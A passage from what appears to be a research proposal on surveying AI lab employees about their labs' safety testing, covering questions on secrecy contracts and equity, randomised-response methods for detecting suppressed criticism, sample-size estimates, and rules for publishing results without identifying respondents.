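| How many of their team would agree with them about the lab's testing | Directly, as a number out of ten |

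The contract question should offer "yes," "no," "not sure" and "I can't say" as answers. An employee who is "not sure" has probably not been deterred by the clause, whatever its terms, and "I can't say" lets people bound to secrecy answer without lying. A lab could help by confirming in writing that taking part breaks no agreement. The survey should ask about vested and unvested equity separately, because dismissal usually threatens only unvested equity.

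Asking half the sample directly and the other half by randomised response lets researchers estimate how much pressure changes the answers. Suppose 20% of staff with large unvested holdings say directly that their lab tested too little, while randomised response puts the figure for similar staff at 35%. Suppose the two figures for staff with little at stake are 33% and 35%. That pattern would be good evidence that money was suppressing criticism. Simply comparing staff with large and small holdings would give much weaker evidence, because people who approve of their company may stay longer and accumulate more stock.

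Researchers would need a large sample to detect this. With 1,200 respondents, 600 for each method, they could reliably detect a gap of about nine points between direct and randomised answers overall, and of about 13 points among the half with the most equity. They could show that the gap was larger in that half than in the other only if the two gaps differed by about 18 points, which is more than in the example. A sample of 1,200 is possible, since 1,134 people had signed the July 2026 letter by the evening it appeared, though Anthropic and OpenAI had backed that letter.

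The researchers should publish the results separately for former and current staff, for people with and without a ban on criticism, and for each equity band, but not for any combination of these groups small enough to identify someone. They should also publish each company's response rate. Nobody from xAI appears to have signed the July letter, so the response rate may be the only figure they can safely release for that company.
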